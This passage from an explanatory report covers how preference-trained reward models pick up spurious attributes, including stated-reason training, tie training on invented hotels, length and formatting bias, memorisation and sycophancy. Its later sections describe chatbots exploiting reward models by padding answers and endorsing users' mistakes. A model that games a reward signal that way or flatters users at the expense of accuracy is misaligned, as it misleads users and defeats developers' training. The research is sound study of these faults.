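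Training makes the first term predict the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, training also pushes the second term to be equal for the two motions, so that colour cannot explain the choice. The table shows accuracy after the colour swap for models that used camera images.

| Reward model | Picking up (trained on two tasks) | Pushing (two tasks) | Picking up (four tasks) | Pulling (four tasks) |
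|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Shared model, no reasons | 16.7% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Shared model, reasons as an extra training signal | 29.0% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 70.7% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The models without reasons had scored at least 83% before the swap, so results as low as 5.3% afterwards mean that they had learned colour instead of size. Part of the improvement comes from sharing one model across tasks with opposite colours, which weakens the overall correlation even without reasons. Sharing the model raised the score on the pulling task from 5.3% to 58.7%, and ReCouPLe added another 39 points.

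People would not have to explain every choice. In a version that used measurements instead of images, accuracy on picking up after the swap was 78.3% when a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons and 82.0% when all of them did. Extra comparisons did not make up for missing reasons. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons without reasons from 200 to 2,000 per task, the shared model improved only from 57.3% to 69.3%.

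All the reasons in these experiments were synthetic and correct. Real people would have to know why they preferred a motion and put it into words, and some would give a plausible reason that was not why they chose it. ReCouPLe would then train the model to rely on the wrong attribute.

Even a correct reason shows only which attribute mattered. If a person values both speed and safety but names only safety, the stricter version pushes the model to give speed no credit for that choice, although speed may have contributed. Hwang and colleagues offer a looser version for such cases, in which the stated reason only has to outweigh the rest, but this still does not show how much speed the person would give up for safety. A reason would not have corrected the feeding robot either. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" names the right attribute, but if every spoon approaches from the front, signed distance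 fits that reason as well as true distance does.

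## Hotel ratings and street numbers, and training on ties

A stated reason helps most when two attributes always vary together in the data, as with the cubes whose colour always matched their size. But Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that even when the correlation is imperfect, more comparisons may not fully separate the attributes without an explanation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training leaves some weight on attributes nobody cares about, even with correct labels and unlimited comparisons.

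The main test concerns hotels. Guests care about price, distance and star rating, but not about the street number. If the better hotels in the training data tend to have higher street numbers, a model may start to recommend hotels because of their street numbers. The proposed remedy adds pairs of equally good hotels to the training data.

### A spurious weight from correct labels

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

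- The score is a weighted sum of the attributes.
- The labels are correct, in the sense that preferences depend only on the valued attributes.
- No attribute is an exact combination of the others, so the correlations are imperfect.
- The number of comparisons is unlimited.
- Training changes the weights so little that the gaps between scores stay well below 1.

The simplest case has one valued attribute, star rating (attribute 1), and one spurious attribute, street number (attribute 2). Let d₁ and d₂ be the winner's lead over the loser on each. A gradient step changes the weight wᵢ on each attribute in proportion to (1 − p) × dᵢ, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded choice. At the start p is ½, so the average step in w₂ is proportional to the average of d₂. If winners have higher street numbers on average, the weight on street number rises from the first step. *Causal Direct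 Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar argument about recommender systems and concludes that the spurious weight keeps growing during training.

An early rise need not last, because p changes as the model learns. For a small score gap g, p is about ½ + g/4. Training settles when the average step is zero for both weights, which gives

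v₁w₁ + cw₂ = 2m₁

cw₁ + v₂w₂ = 2m₂.

Here m₁ and m₂ are the winners' average leads, v₁ and v₂ are the averages of d₁² and d₂², and c is the average of d₁d₂. (The weights include DPO's constant β.) The solution for the spurious weight is

w₂ = 2(v₁m₂ − cm₁) / (v₁v₂ − c²).

The weight can therefore arise in two ways. If the two leads are unrelated, so that c = 0, it equals 2m₂/v₂ and comes entirely from the average difference in street number between winners and losers. If that average difference is zero but the leads are correlated, the weight is −2cm₁/(v₁v₂ − c²). Moya and colleagues describe this as weight leaking from valued attributes into spurious ones, but the minus sign means that a positive correlation by itself would make the model prefer low street numbers.

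When better hotels have higher street numbers, m₂ and c are usually both positive, so the two effects oppose each other. According to the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that the effects would have zero probability of cancelling exactly if the averages were arbitrary numbers.

### When the two effects cancel

However, the averages come from people's choices, so they are not arbitrary. According to a textbook result, if people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, a logistic regression on the right attributes recovers their true weights, including any that are zero, as the data grow. This seems to contradict the theorem.

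To see how both can be true, suppose that only star rating matters and has a small true weight w. If the hotel listed first leads by x₁ stars, it wins with probability about ½ + wx₁/4. Averaged over all pairs, the winners' leads are m₁ = wv₁/2 and m₂ = wc/2. Then v₁m₂ = cm₁, so the solution is w₁ = w and w₂ = 0. Winners still have higher street numbers on average, but only by as much as the correlation with star rating explains, and the fit accounts for that correlation.

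The effects also cancel if the differences between hotels are normally distributed and people look only at attributes they value, however noisy their choices are. So the theorem's unlikely coincidences include some very natural cases.

With full training and unlimited data, a spurious weight survives only if people's choices depart from the Bradley-Terry curve and the attributes also lack a straight-line relationship. For example, suppose one hotel leads by one star in half the comparisons and by three in the rest, and people choose the better hotel 60% of the time in both cases. Under Bradley-Terry, they would choose it more often when its lead was larger. Suppose also that the better hotel belongs to a chain one tier higher 80% of the time and one tier lower otherwise, whatever its lead in stars. The formula gives a weight of 0.14 per star and 0.07 per tier. The model therefore treats a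 tier as worth about half a star, even though tier has no effect on people's choices, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

If people always chose the better hotel, the formula would give the same ratio, but with score gaps of up to 2.5, which are too large for the approximation. With longer training, the weight on stars would then become much larger than the weight on tiers. So with perfectly consistent labels, the assumption of small weight changes holds only if training stops early.

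In one of the paper's experiments, simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula and ignored the spurious attributes. The weights on those attributes overshot early in training and then drifted down, as the textbook result would predict, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the formula's prediction. Moya and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the size of the score gaps.

Another of their linear experiments is harder to explain. The labels again depended only on valued attributes, but accuracy with the spurious attributes reversed stayed just below 50% even as the number of comparisons rose to 50,000. The researchers capped the total size of the weights, which can leave some weight on a correlated attribute, but this effect seems too weak to push accuracy below chance.

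### How a tie shrinks a spurious weight

A tie is a pair of options judged equally good overall. Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data as ordinary comparisons and pick the winner at random. A developer could also include each tie twice, once with each option as the winner. Either way, the labels are balanced and the training method stays the same.

Suppose two hotels have the same price, distance and star rating, but one belongs to a chain two tiers higher, and the model gives each tier a weight of 1. The model scores the higher-tier hotel 2 points above the other and expects it to win 88% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two possible labels have these effects on the weight:

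- If the higher-tier hotel wins, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.12 × 2 = 0.024.
- If it loses, the weight falls by 0.1 × 0.88 × 2 = 0.176.

With balanced labels, the average change is −0.076. The downward step is larger because the loss is convex, which means a confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident right one lowers it. As the weight approaches zero, the two steps become equal in size and cancel, so the weight settles there. The weights on price, distance and star rating don't change, because the hotels are equal on those attributes.

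A ridge penalty also shrinks weights, but it shrinks the useful ones too. Ties act only on attributes that differ between the tied options. In the linear theory with small weights, suppose that ties make up 30% of the data and that the spurious differences have five times the variance in ties that they have in other pairs. Under the paper's conditions, the spurious weight falls to at most

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 5) = 32%

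of its former size, and simulations matched this prediction closely. The proof needs an extra assumption to rule out ties that reduce one spurious weight but strengthen the pull on others.

Another remedy is to train on pairs in which the better hotel belongs to the lower-tier chain. Each pair gives only the larger, downward step, so it works faster than a tie. But someone has to know which attribute is spurious, and too many of these pairs would make the model penalise high-tier chains. The researchers' post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, argues that ties can also reduce weights on attributes nobody has identified, as long as some tied options differ in them.

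### Llama and the hotels

Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The model read descriptions of two invented hotels and recommended one. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better, and the labels always matched the formula. During training, seven spurious attributes depended on the hotel's quality, with a correlation of 0.99. They were street number, floor number, building age, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees.

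The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary comparisons, with or without added ties, which were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best possible spurious attributes and the other had the worst. In an uninformative tie, the spurious attributes still followed quality, so they hardly differed between the hotels. Each test had 2,000 pairs.

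| Training data | Matched test | Correlation removed | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The matched test could not have revealed the fault, because all three models score within about a point of each other on it. The ties were added to the 5,000 comparisons, so part of the gain could come from the extra training. But the uninformative ties added just as much data and raised accuracy on the reversed test by only 13 points, while the informative ties raised it by 23.

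We can roughly estimate how heavily each model relied on the spurious attributes by assuming that its score gap is the true difference in quality, plus k times the spurious difference, plus random error, with everything normally distributed. The matched and reversed scores then imply that k was 0.79 without ties, 0.52 with uninformative ties and 0.29 with informative ones. These values predict scores of 77%, 81% and 87% when the correlation is removed. The observed scores were 74%, 82% and 83%, so the calculation is only approximate, but it suggests that informative ties removed more than half of the reliance on spurious attributes and left a substantial part.

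In a separate set of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11 points, from a baseline of 64%. This was half the 22-point gain from making ties 50% of the data.

### A network that did not improve with more data

The hotel test did not vary the number of ordinary comparisons, so it cannot show whether more of them would have helped. Moya and colleagues varied this number when training a small neural network on simulated options. Its accuracy on the reversed test stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with the larger training sets.

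This supports the theorem less strongly than it appears to, because the experiment differs from the theory in an important way. Each option had a hidden quality that determined the labels, and the network received only a scrambled mixture of ten valued measurements, ten spurious ones and a single shortcut. Each valued measurement was the quality plus random noise as large as the variation in quality itself. The shortcut was six times the quality plus noise of only 0.15. If the errors were independent, the shortcut measured quality more than ten times as precisely as all the valued measurements together.

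The shortcut was therefore the best available predictor of the labels, and even a perfect statistical method would have relied on it. More data of the same kind could not have helped, because the network lacked accurate information about what people valued. The feeding robot that could not observe the food had a similar problem. The experiment shows that ties can reduce reliance on a very good shortcut, but not that a model with accurate measurements of the valued attributes would stay at 25%.

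### Choosing which ties to use

A tie changes nothing if the model already scores both options equally. In the notation used above, a tie with score gap g and spurious difference d changes the weight by an average of

−(learning rate) × ½ × tanh(g/2) × d,

where tanh is a function that equals zero at g = 0 and levels off at 1 for large positive gaps. In October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, used this formula to choose ties from a large pool. They first trained a model without ties and then ranked the candidates in one of two ways.

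The more thorough ranking estimates each tie's influence, which is how much adding it would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious attributes, accounting for how the other comparisons counteract the change. A tie's influence can even be harmful if training compensates by raising the weight on another spurious attribute. The calculation takes a lot of computation, and its exact form requires knowing which attributes are spurious.

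The ranking that needs less compute uses only the absolute size of the score gap, so the developer just has to run the model on each option. It worked about as well as the influence ranking in most tests, and better in one.

On a version of the hotel task, training on 500 ties chosen for their large score gaps raised accuracy on the reversed test to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. Training on 300 chosen ties also gave higher accuracy than training on 750 random ones. In a second task, the better of two chatbot replies was always the safer one. The researchers inserted emojis so that safer replies usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. Here 500 chosen ties gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for random ones. The advantage shrinks as the chosen ties make up more of the pool.

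The method saves training time but does not reduce the work of making the pool. Moya and colleagues created each tie by copying the winning option and changing only its spurious attributes, so they knew that the two versions were equally good or nearly so. If people declared the ties instead, mistaken ties could be more common among the pairs with the largest score gaps than in the whole pool, because a large gap may mean either that the model relies on a spurious attribute or that one option is better and the judge missed it.

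### Invented hotels and real judges

The hotel results probably overstate how much harm spurious attributes do in ordinary data. A correlation of 0.99 is extreme, and seven attributes all pointed in the same direction. With noisy choices at that correlation, estimating the difference between two weights reasonably well would take at least 80,000 comparisons, as calculated earlier. The hotel labels contained no noise, which makes learning easier, but 5,000 comparisons may still have been too few. The model also had only about a billion parameters and was trained on the data only once. A larger model might treat street numbers as irrelevant from the start, or it might be better at finding subtle shortcuts.

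Real answers seem to contain hidden signals of this kind. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied DPO on answers from a single pair of models, with the same model's answer always counted as the winner. The trained models became better at telling winners from losers without a matching improvement in their own answers. The paper concludes that the models had learned systematic differences between the two sources besides the intended one. It did not test ties, and no published study appears to have used ordinary human preference data to test Moya and colleagues' method against known faults such as length bias.

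Natural ties are harder to get than invented ones, because somebody has to judge that two answers are equally good. A commenter on the post raised this problem. Suppose that how good an answer looks at a glance correlates at 0.8 with how good it actually is, and how good it looks after careful study correlates at 0.95. If careful judges declare the ties, training can reduce the weight the model puts on looking good at a glance. The researchers agreed that training cannot make the model's judgement better than the careful judges'. If even careful judges miss an error, they will declare the flawed answer tied with a correct one, and the model will learn to treat the two as equal.

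Ties caused by rounding are less of a problem. If a judge gives whole-number ratings, two answers with the same rating may still differ slightly in quality. These small differences roughly average out if they favour neither kind of answer. In the paper's simulations, near-ties still reduced spurious weights when the remaining differences in valued attributes were small compared with the differences in spurious attributes.

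### A tie as an exchange rate

Errors that consistently favour one attribute do not average out. With balanced labels, the loss on a tie is lowest when the model scores the two options equally:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = 0, so w₁/w₂ = −d₂/d₁.

If the tied options differ in only one attribute, the solution is to give that attribute a weight of zero. If they differ in two valued attributes, the tie implies an exchange rate between them. With the earlier weights of 0.25 for clarity and 0.75 for thoroughness, an answer that is three units clearer ties with one that is one unit more thorough, and training on this tie supports the correct rate.

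Suppose a judge calls two answers equal when one is one unit clearer and the other is one unit more thorough. A model with the correct weights scores the thorough answer half a point higher. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on this tie with balanced labels raises the weight on clarity by an average of 0.012 and lowers the weight on thoroughness by the same amount. If the judge keeps making this mistake, training on the ties moves the weights away from the correct rate and towards one-to-one. Ordinary comparisons counteract this change, but only weakly if clarity and thoroughness are strongly correlated in them.

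A judge who is swayed by a spurious attribute does similar damage. For example, a judge who treats 100 extra words as worth half a unit of thoroughness will declare a tie between a thorough answer and one that is half a unit less thorough but 100 words longer. Training on such ties moves the model's weight on length towards the judge's rate, when the aim was to move it towards zero. A model whose weight was already zero would gain a length bias.

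Developers can reduce this risk by making ties the way Moya and colleagues did, changing only attributes they are confident nobody values. This works for street numbers but is harder for an attribute such as length, which some readers care about. Ties between options that differ in several valued attributes could still be useful, because a correct tie gives direct evidence of an exchange rate that ordinary comparisons may leave uncertain. But the judge has to know that rate accurately, and balanced labels produce the same training data whether the judge is slightly hesitant or firmly believes the options are equal.

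## Answer length, format and quality in chatbot reward models

Longer chatbot answers are often better. Explaining every step of a tax form takes more words than explaining half of them, and a numbered list makes the steps easier to follow. Some people want length itself, as when they ask for a 1,000-word essay. In other cases length is only a sign of completeness, and a reward model that adds points for length will favour padding.

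*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models' scores correlated strongly with length, and that balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data did not always remove the bias. Preferred responses are longer on average in several popular datasets, including SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, according to *RRM* (2024). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models also rely on paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

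### Answers that differ in one attribute

One way to separate the extra words from the information in them is to use counterfactual pairs, each consisting of two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in one attribute only. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used such pairs to study five attributes:

- length
- structure, meaning bulleted or numbered lists
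- jargon that the question does not call for
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

For each attribute, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to have more of the attribute, and rewrote that version to have less of it. The researchers paired the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would be similar in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, which required expert knowledge, the three judges were the researchers.

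The study reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the attribute. The ideal skew is the share in which people prefer that version, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

On average, four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Models and people both preferred lists about 90% of the time. Average miscalibration over the five attributes was 39.4%, ranging from about 13% for structure to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also often disagreed with people, especially about length and vagueness.

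The low disagreement rate for structure is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who each independently picked the list 90% of the time would disagree on only 18% of pairs. For length, some of the disagreement comes from the human judges. Their published agreement rate implies that all three agreed on only about one pair in six, so other judges might have reversed many of the majority verdicts.

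The rewrites also changed more than one attribute. In the paper's example, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, and uses much more technical language. A model may prefer the long answer for its detail, and a person may reject it for its jargon. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is large enough to show clearly that models and people differ, but we cannot attribute all of it to length.

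### What the training data explains

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. A model could learn to favour both attributes from these imbalances.

The preference for long answers is harder to explain this way. People usually chose the shorter version in the counterfactual pairs, and length had much the same correlation with their choices in the training sample, so that correlation alone would hardly lead a model to favour long answers. Length may have gained weight through its correlation with other attributes, since an attribute's weight in a model with many attributes can have the opposite sign to its overall correlation with the labels. The preference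 may also have come from the underlying language model, as some value biases did in the experiment with Llama and Gemma.

On the counterfactual pairs, the five attributes' average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training amplifies small imbalances in the data. They did not train models on data with different imbalances, so this remains a hypothesis.

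### Comparisons that reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit its training data by memorising individual comparisons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on two datasets, PRISM and Community, in which people chatted with language models and rated the answers. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs of answers from 21 models. The English part of Community has 137,000 pairs, all from a single model.

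For each dataset, the researchers trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. The memorisation score of a pair is

average P(recorded choice) when the pair was in training − average P(recorded choice) when it was not.

If the models give the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 otherwise, the score is 0.5. The researchers always left out all of a person's pairs together, so a model could not learn that person's tastes from their other choices. They then trained a second network to predict these quantities from attributes of the answers and facts about the dataset, and calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions.

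In PRISM, the most important predictor was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models never received the chatbots' names, so they must have relied on differences in style. They generally scored some chatbots' answers higher and had to memorise the cases in which a usually weaker chatbot won. This shortcut worked well on average because their ranking of the chatbots was close to people's. It would be much less useful for comparing answers from a new chatbot or two answers from the same chatbot.

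That shortcut was impossible in Community, but another appeared. Reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The models seem to have memorised something about how this group wrote or chose, although the researchers did not identify what.

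In a third pattern, the models predicted unseen pairs well when the longer or more complex answer had won, but had to memorise pairs in which it had lost. They also predicted well when people preferred an answer that complied with the request, but had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models apply simple rules too broadly to unseen pairs.

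This is plausible, but a model with exactly the right weight on length would show a similar pattern. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time and the model has no other information about the pairs. A well-calibrated model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.6 when the longer answer won and 0.4 when the shorter one did. If training then raises both to 0.9, the memorisation scores are 0.3 and 0.5. Exceptions to any real regularity need more memorisation, so the scores don't establish that the weight on length is too high. The counterfactual pairs are better evidence because they compare the models with people on the same answers.

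To study memorisation, the researchers also trained their models for three times as long as was best for accuracy on new data, so ordinary reward models probably memorise less. The PRISM experiment gave similar results when repeated with a model three times as large, but both models were small.

### Different judges and datasets, different weights

Attributes such as length and eloquence have no fixed relation to quality, so the weight a reward model gives them depends on its training data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared an open reward model before and after additional training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They had GPT-4 label the attributes of each text and fitted the reward model's scores to these labels. With the other attributes held fixed, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before this training and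 2.09 points higher after it. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) applied a similar method to 21 language models acting as judges. Each judge picked the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 datasets. In separate questions, it picked the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or verbosity. A logistic regression then estimated the weight of each attribute in each judge's overall choices.

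The judges often agreed on how answers differed but weighted those differences differently. With two unreliable judges excluded, pairs of judges that preferred different answers still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons that both could make consistently. When Cao and colleagues used the same attribute judgements for every judge, the fitted weights of two judges correlated at only 0.575 on average. Correctness had less weight than instruction-following in one Gemma model and less weight than empathy in another.

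Cao and colleagues simulated judges with identical weights to test whether the regression had divided weight arbitrarily among the 87 overlapping attributes. The simulated judges' fitted weights correlated at 0.944, compared with 0.609 for the real judges in the matching analysis, so estimation error explains only a small part of the differences between the real judges. The weights on individual attributes are still uncertain, because the regression used a ridge penalty, which tends to spread weight across correlated attributes such as verbosity and level of detail.

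The datasets differed even more on length. In Nectar, which was labelled by AI, choosing the more verbose answer matched the label 79% of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, where benchmarks determine which answer is better, it matched only 27% of the time. Choosing the more concise answer matched 34% of the time in Nectar and 78% in PPE Best-of-K. These figures were calculated without holding other attributes fixed, so they are not exchange rates, and they partly reflect how each dataset's creators selected the pairs. But a reward model that learned from Nectar to rely on length would do much worse than chance on PPE Best-of-K. Correctness, by contrast, predicted the winner better than chance in all 17 datasets.

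Cao and colleagues also fitted new weights to each dataset's labels while leaving the attribute judgements unchanged. This raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Refitting the weights helps a judge match a particular dataset, but a developer still has to decide which dataset's labels reflect the right preference about length.

### A length correction compared with counterfactual training

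The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the learned score:

corrected score = score − α × length,

where the developer chooses α. *CoLD* (2025) includes such a term in reward models for mathematical reasoning, together with a learned estimate of subtler effects of wordiness. A more elaborate method, ODIN, trains one score to capture length and another to capture quality, and discourages the quality score from correlating with length. Only the quality score then trains the chatbot.

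*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROME, a method that adds two kinds of training pairs, and compares it with ODIN. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them, and the better version is labelled as preferred. The second kind puts two existing answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, because neither answers that question. The researchers therefore do not need to know which spurious attributes the reward model might exploit.

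They used each reward model to train the same chatbot with DPO and tested the resulting chatbots on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a chatbot would win if both answers were equally long.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length (characters) |
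|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| CROME | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

ODIN nearly halved the length of the answers, but the length-controlled win rate fell by 11 points, which suggests that the correction removed useful information along with the padding. CROME shortened the answers by only 4% and raised the win rate by 7.5 points. A developer who measured success by length alone would choose ODIN, even though it lowered the win rate. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports that regularising the reward model during training, a less direct method, gave better results than a plain length penalty.

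Srivastava and colleagues separately ran a reversed test for length, using comparisons in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens (short pieces of text) shorter than the wrong one. The standard reward model got 63.5% of them right and CROME 83.2%. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, but CROME's overall accuracy also rose, from 81.2% to 87.8%, so it did not simply learn to prefer short answers. CROME improved most on safety questions, so part of its gain on the reversed test may have come from recognising good refusals, which are often short.

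CROME's pairs also bring in knowledge from the language model that writes them. Overall accuracy rose by 7.2 points in one comparison when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the pairs, but by only 4.5 when the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a more targeted kind of counterfactual training. They took existing comparisons, had GPT-4o add the unwanted attribute to the losing answer, and kept that answer as the loser. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples for each attribute.

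| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people on individual pairs hardly improved. The models may have learned a general dislike of length without learning when people welcome it. (The intervals treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although the pairs were the same, so they are probably too wide.)

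The results for structure show that this design can overcorrect. The models already gave lists about as much weight as people did, so pushing them away from lists could only make the match worse. Too much of this training can push a weight below zero, as with the hotel pairs in which the better hotel belonged to the lower-tier chain.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using counterfactual answers only as a check. During training, it measures how much the score gap between the two answers changes when simple rules neutralise the winner's formatting, wordiness or tone. If the gap changes a lot, it gives the comparison less weight. On the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, a 4-billion-parameter reward model improved from 41.3% to 50.0%, with almost no change on easy pairs. But guessing would also give 50%, so the model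 still could not tell the better answer from the more elaborate one. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

### When removing the effect of length goes too far

A developer might want length to have no weight, or might want scores to be uncorrelated with length. These goals sound alike but conflict whenever longer answers tend to be more complete. Suppose people care only about completeness, which correlates with length at 0.8, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. The correct score is completeness alone, and it correlates with length at 0.8. To make the score uncorrelated with length, we would have to use

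score = completeness − 0.8 × length,

which penalises length heavily. This score has a correlation of only 0.6 with completeness and ranks 30% of pairs in the wrong order. At a correlation of 0.6 between length and completeness, it would still get 20% wrong.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) adopts the first goal and tests whether length changes the score when correctness is held fixed. It uses school maths problems because a correct solution can be brief or wordy. An older reward model was better at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Some of the best recent models instead penalised wordiness.

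The correct weight on length varies between requests. A penalty of 0.3 points per 100 words might be reasonable for a factual question, where it takes off 0.6 points for 200 words of padding. But suppose a user asks for a 1,200-word essay, and readers would prefer a full essay to a 300-word one 90% of the time, a lead of 2.2 points. The same penalty takes 2.7 points more off the full essay than off the short one, so the short one wins. A curved penalty, like the one that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimates from the relation between length and reward, can treat the hundredth word differently from the thousandth. But if it depends only on length, it still treats the essay and a padded factual answer of the same length alike.

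*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that mitigating a single bias redirects optimisation pressure towards others. If a correction for length stops extra words from raising the score, for example, training may produce more bold type or more confident phrasing.

When a program can check answers, developers can reward brevity only in correct ones. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) trained reasoning models with a bonus for short answers. Models trained with the bonus only for correct answers were more accurate and wrote less than models trained with it for all answers, because a bonus for all answers let a short wrong answer earn as much as a long correct one. Essays and advice have no such check, so developers would need people to compare long and short answers to the same request, including requests for which the long one is better.

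## Agreeing with the user and being correct

Users often state their own view when they ask a question, and that view is often right. The correct answer then agrees with the user, so a reward model that gives points for agreement makes few mistakes. But when the user is wrong, the points for agreement go to an incorrect answer. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it endorses a user's mistakes or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy.

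Suppose a reward model gives agreement the weight w₁ and correctness the weight w₂. When the user's claim is true, the agreeing answer is also the correct one, so these comparisons determine only the sum of the weights, as with clarity and thoroughness. When the claim is false, the agreeing answer is incorrect, so its score minus that of an otherwise similar correction is w₁ − w₂. The model therefore ranks the correction higher as long as correctness has the larger weight.

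### What human choices reward

Much of the research on this question builds on a regression by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers on about two dozen attributes, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and to label which answer had more of each or whether they were equal. They then fit a logistic regression to predict the human choices from these labels.

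The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other attributes equal, more of one attribute raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to at most about 56%. Truthfulness made an answer more likely to be chosen, as did agreement with the user's beliefs, which was consistently among the strongest predictors, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher.

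GPT-4 had labelled agreement with stated beliefs and agreement with implied beliefs separately. The two were too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects reliably, so Sharma and colleagues reported only the combined effect. Agreement and truthfulness may be hard to separate too. If GPT-4 sometimes mislabelled which answer was more truthful, the regression would attribute some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement, because users are often right. The question about agreement also covered the user's preferences, and respecting a preference is not sycophantic. So the regression shows that agreement predicts people's choices, but it doesn't show how often they prefer a false answer to a true one.

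The same paper tested this more directly, with prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement above a short denial 95% of the time. The denials gave no explanation, so the reward model may have been partly rewarding detail. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, and the researchers had made the endorsements unusually persuasive by picking the best of 4,096 attempts.

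*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated users' true claims from false ones in real preference data. A language model graded whether the user's claim was true and how far each answer agreed with it, in 41,783 interactions from three datasets. The datasets were HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers; and Community Alignment, which recruited judges in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

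| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
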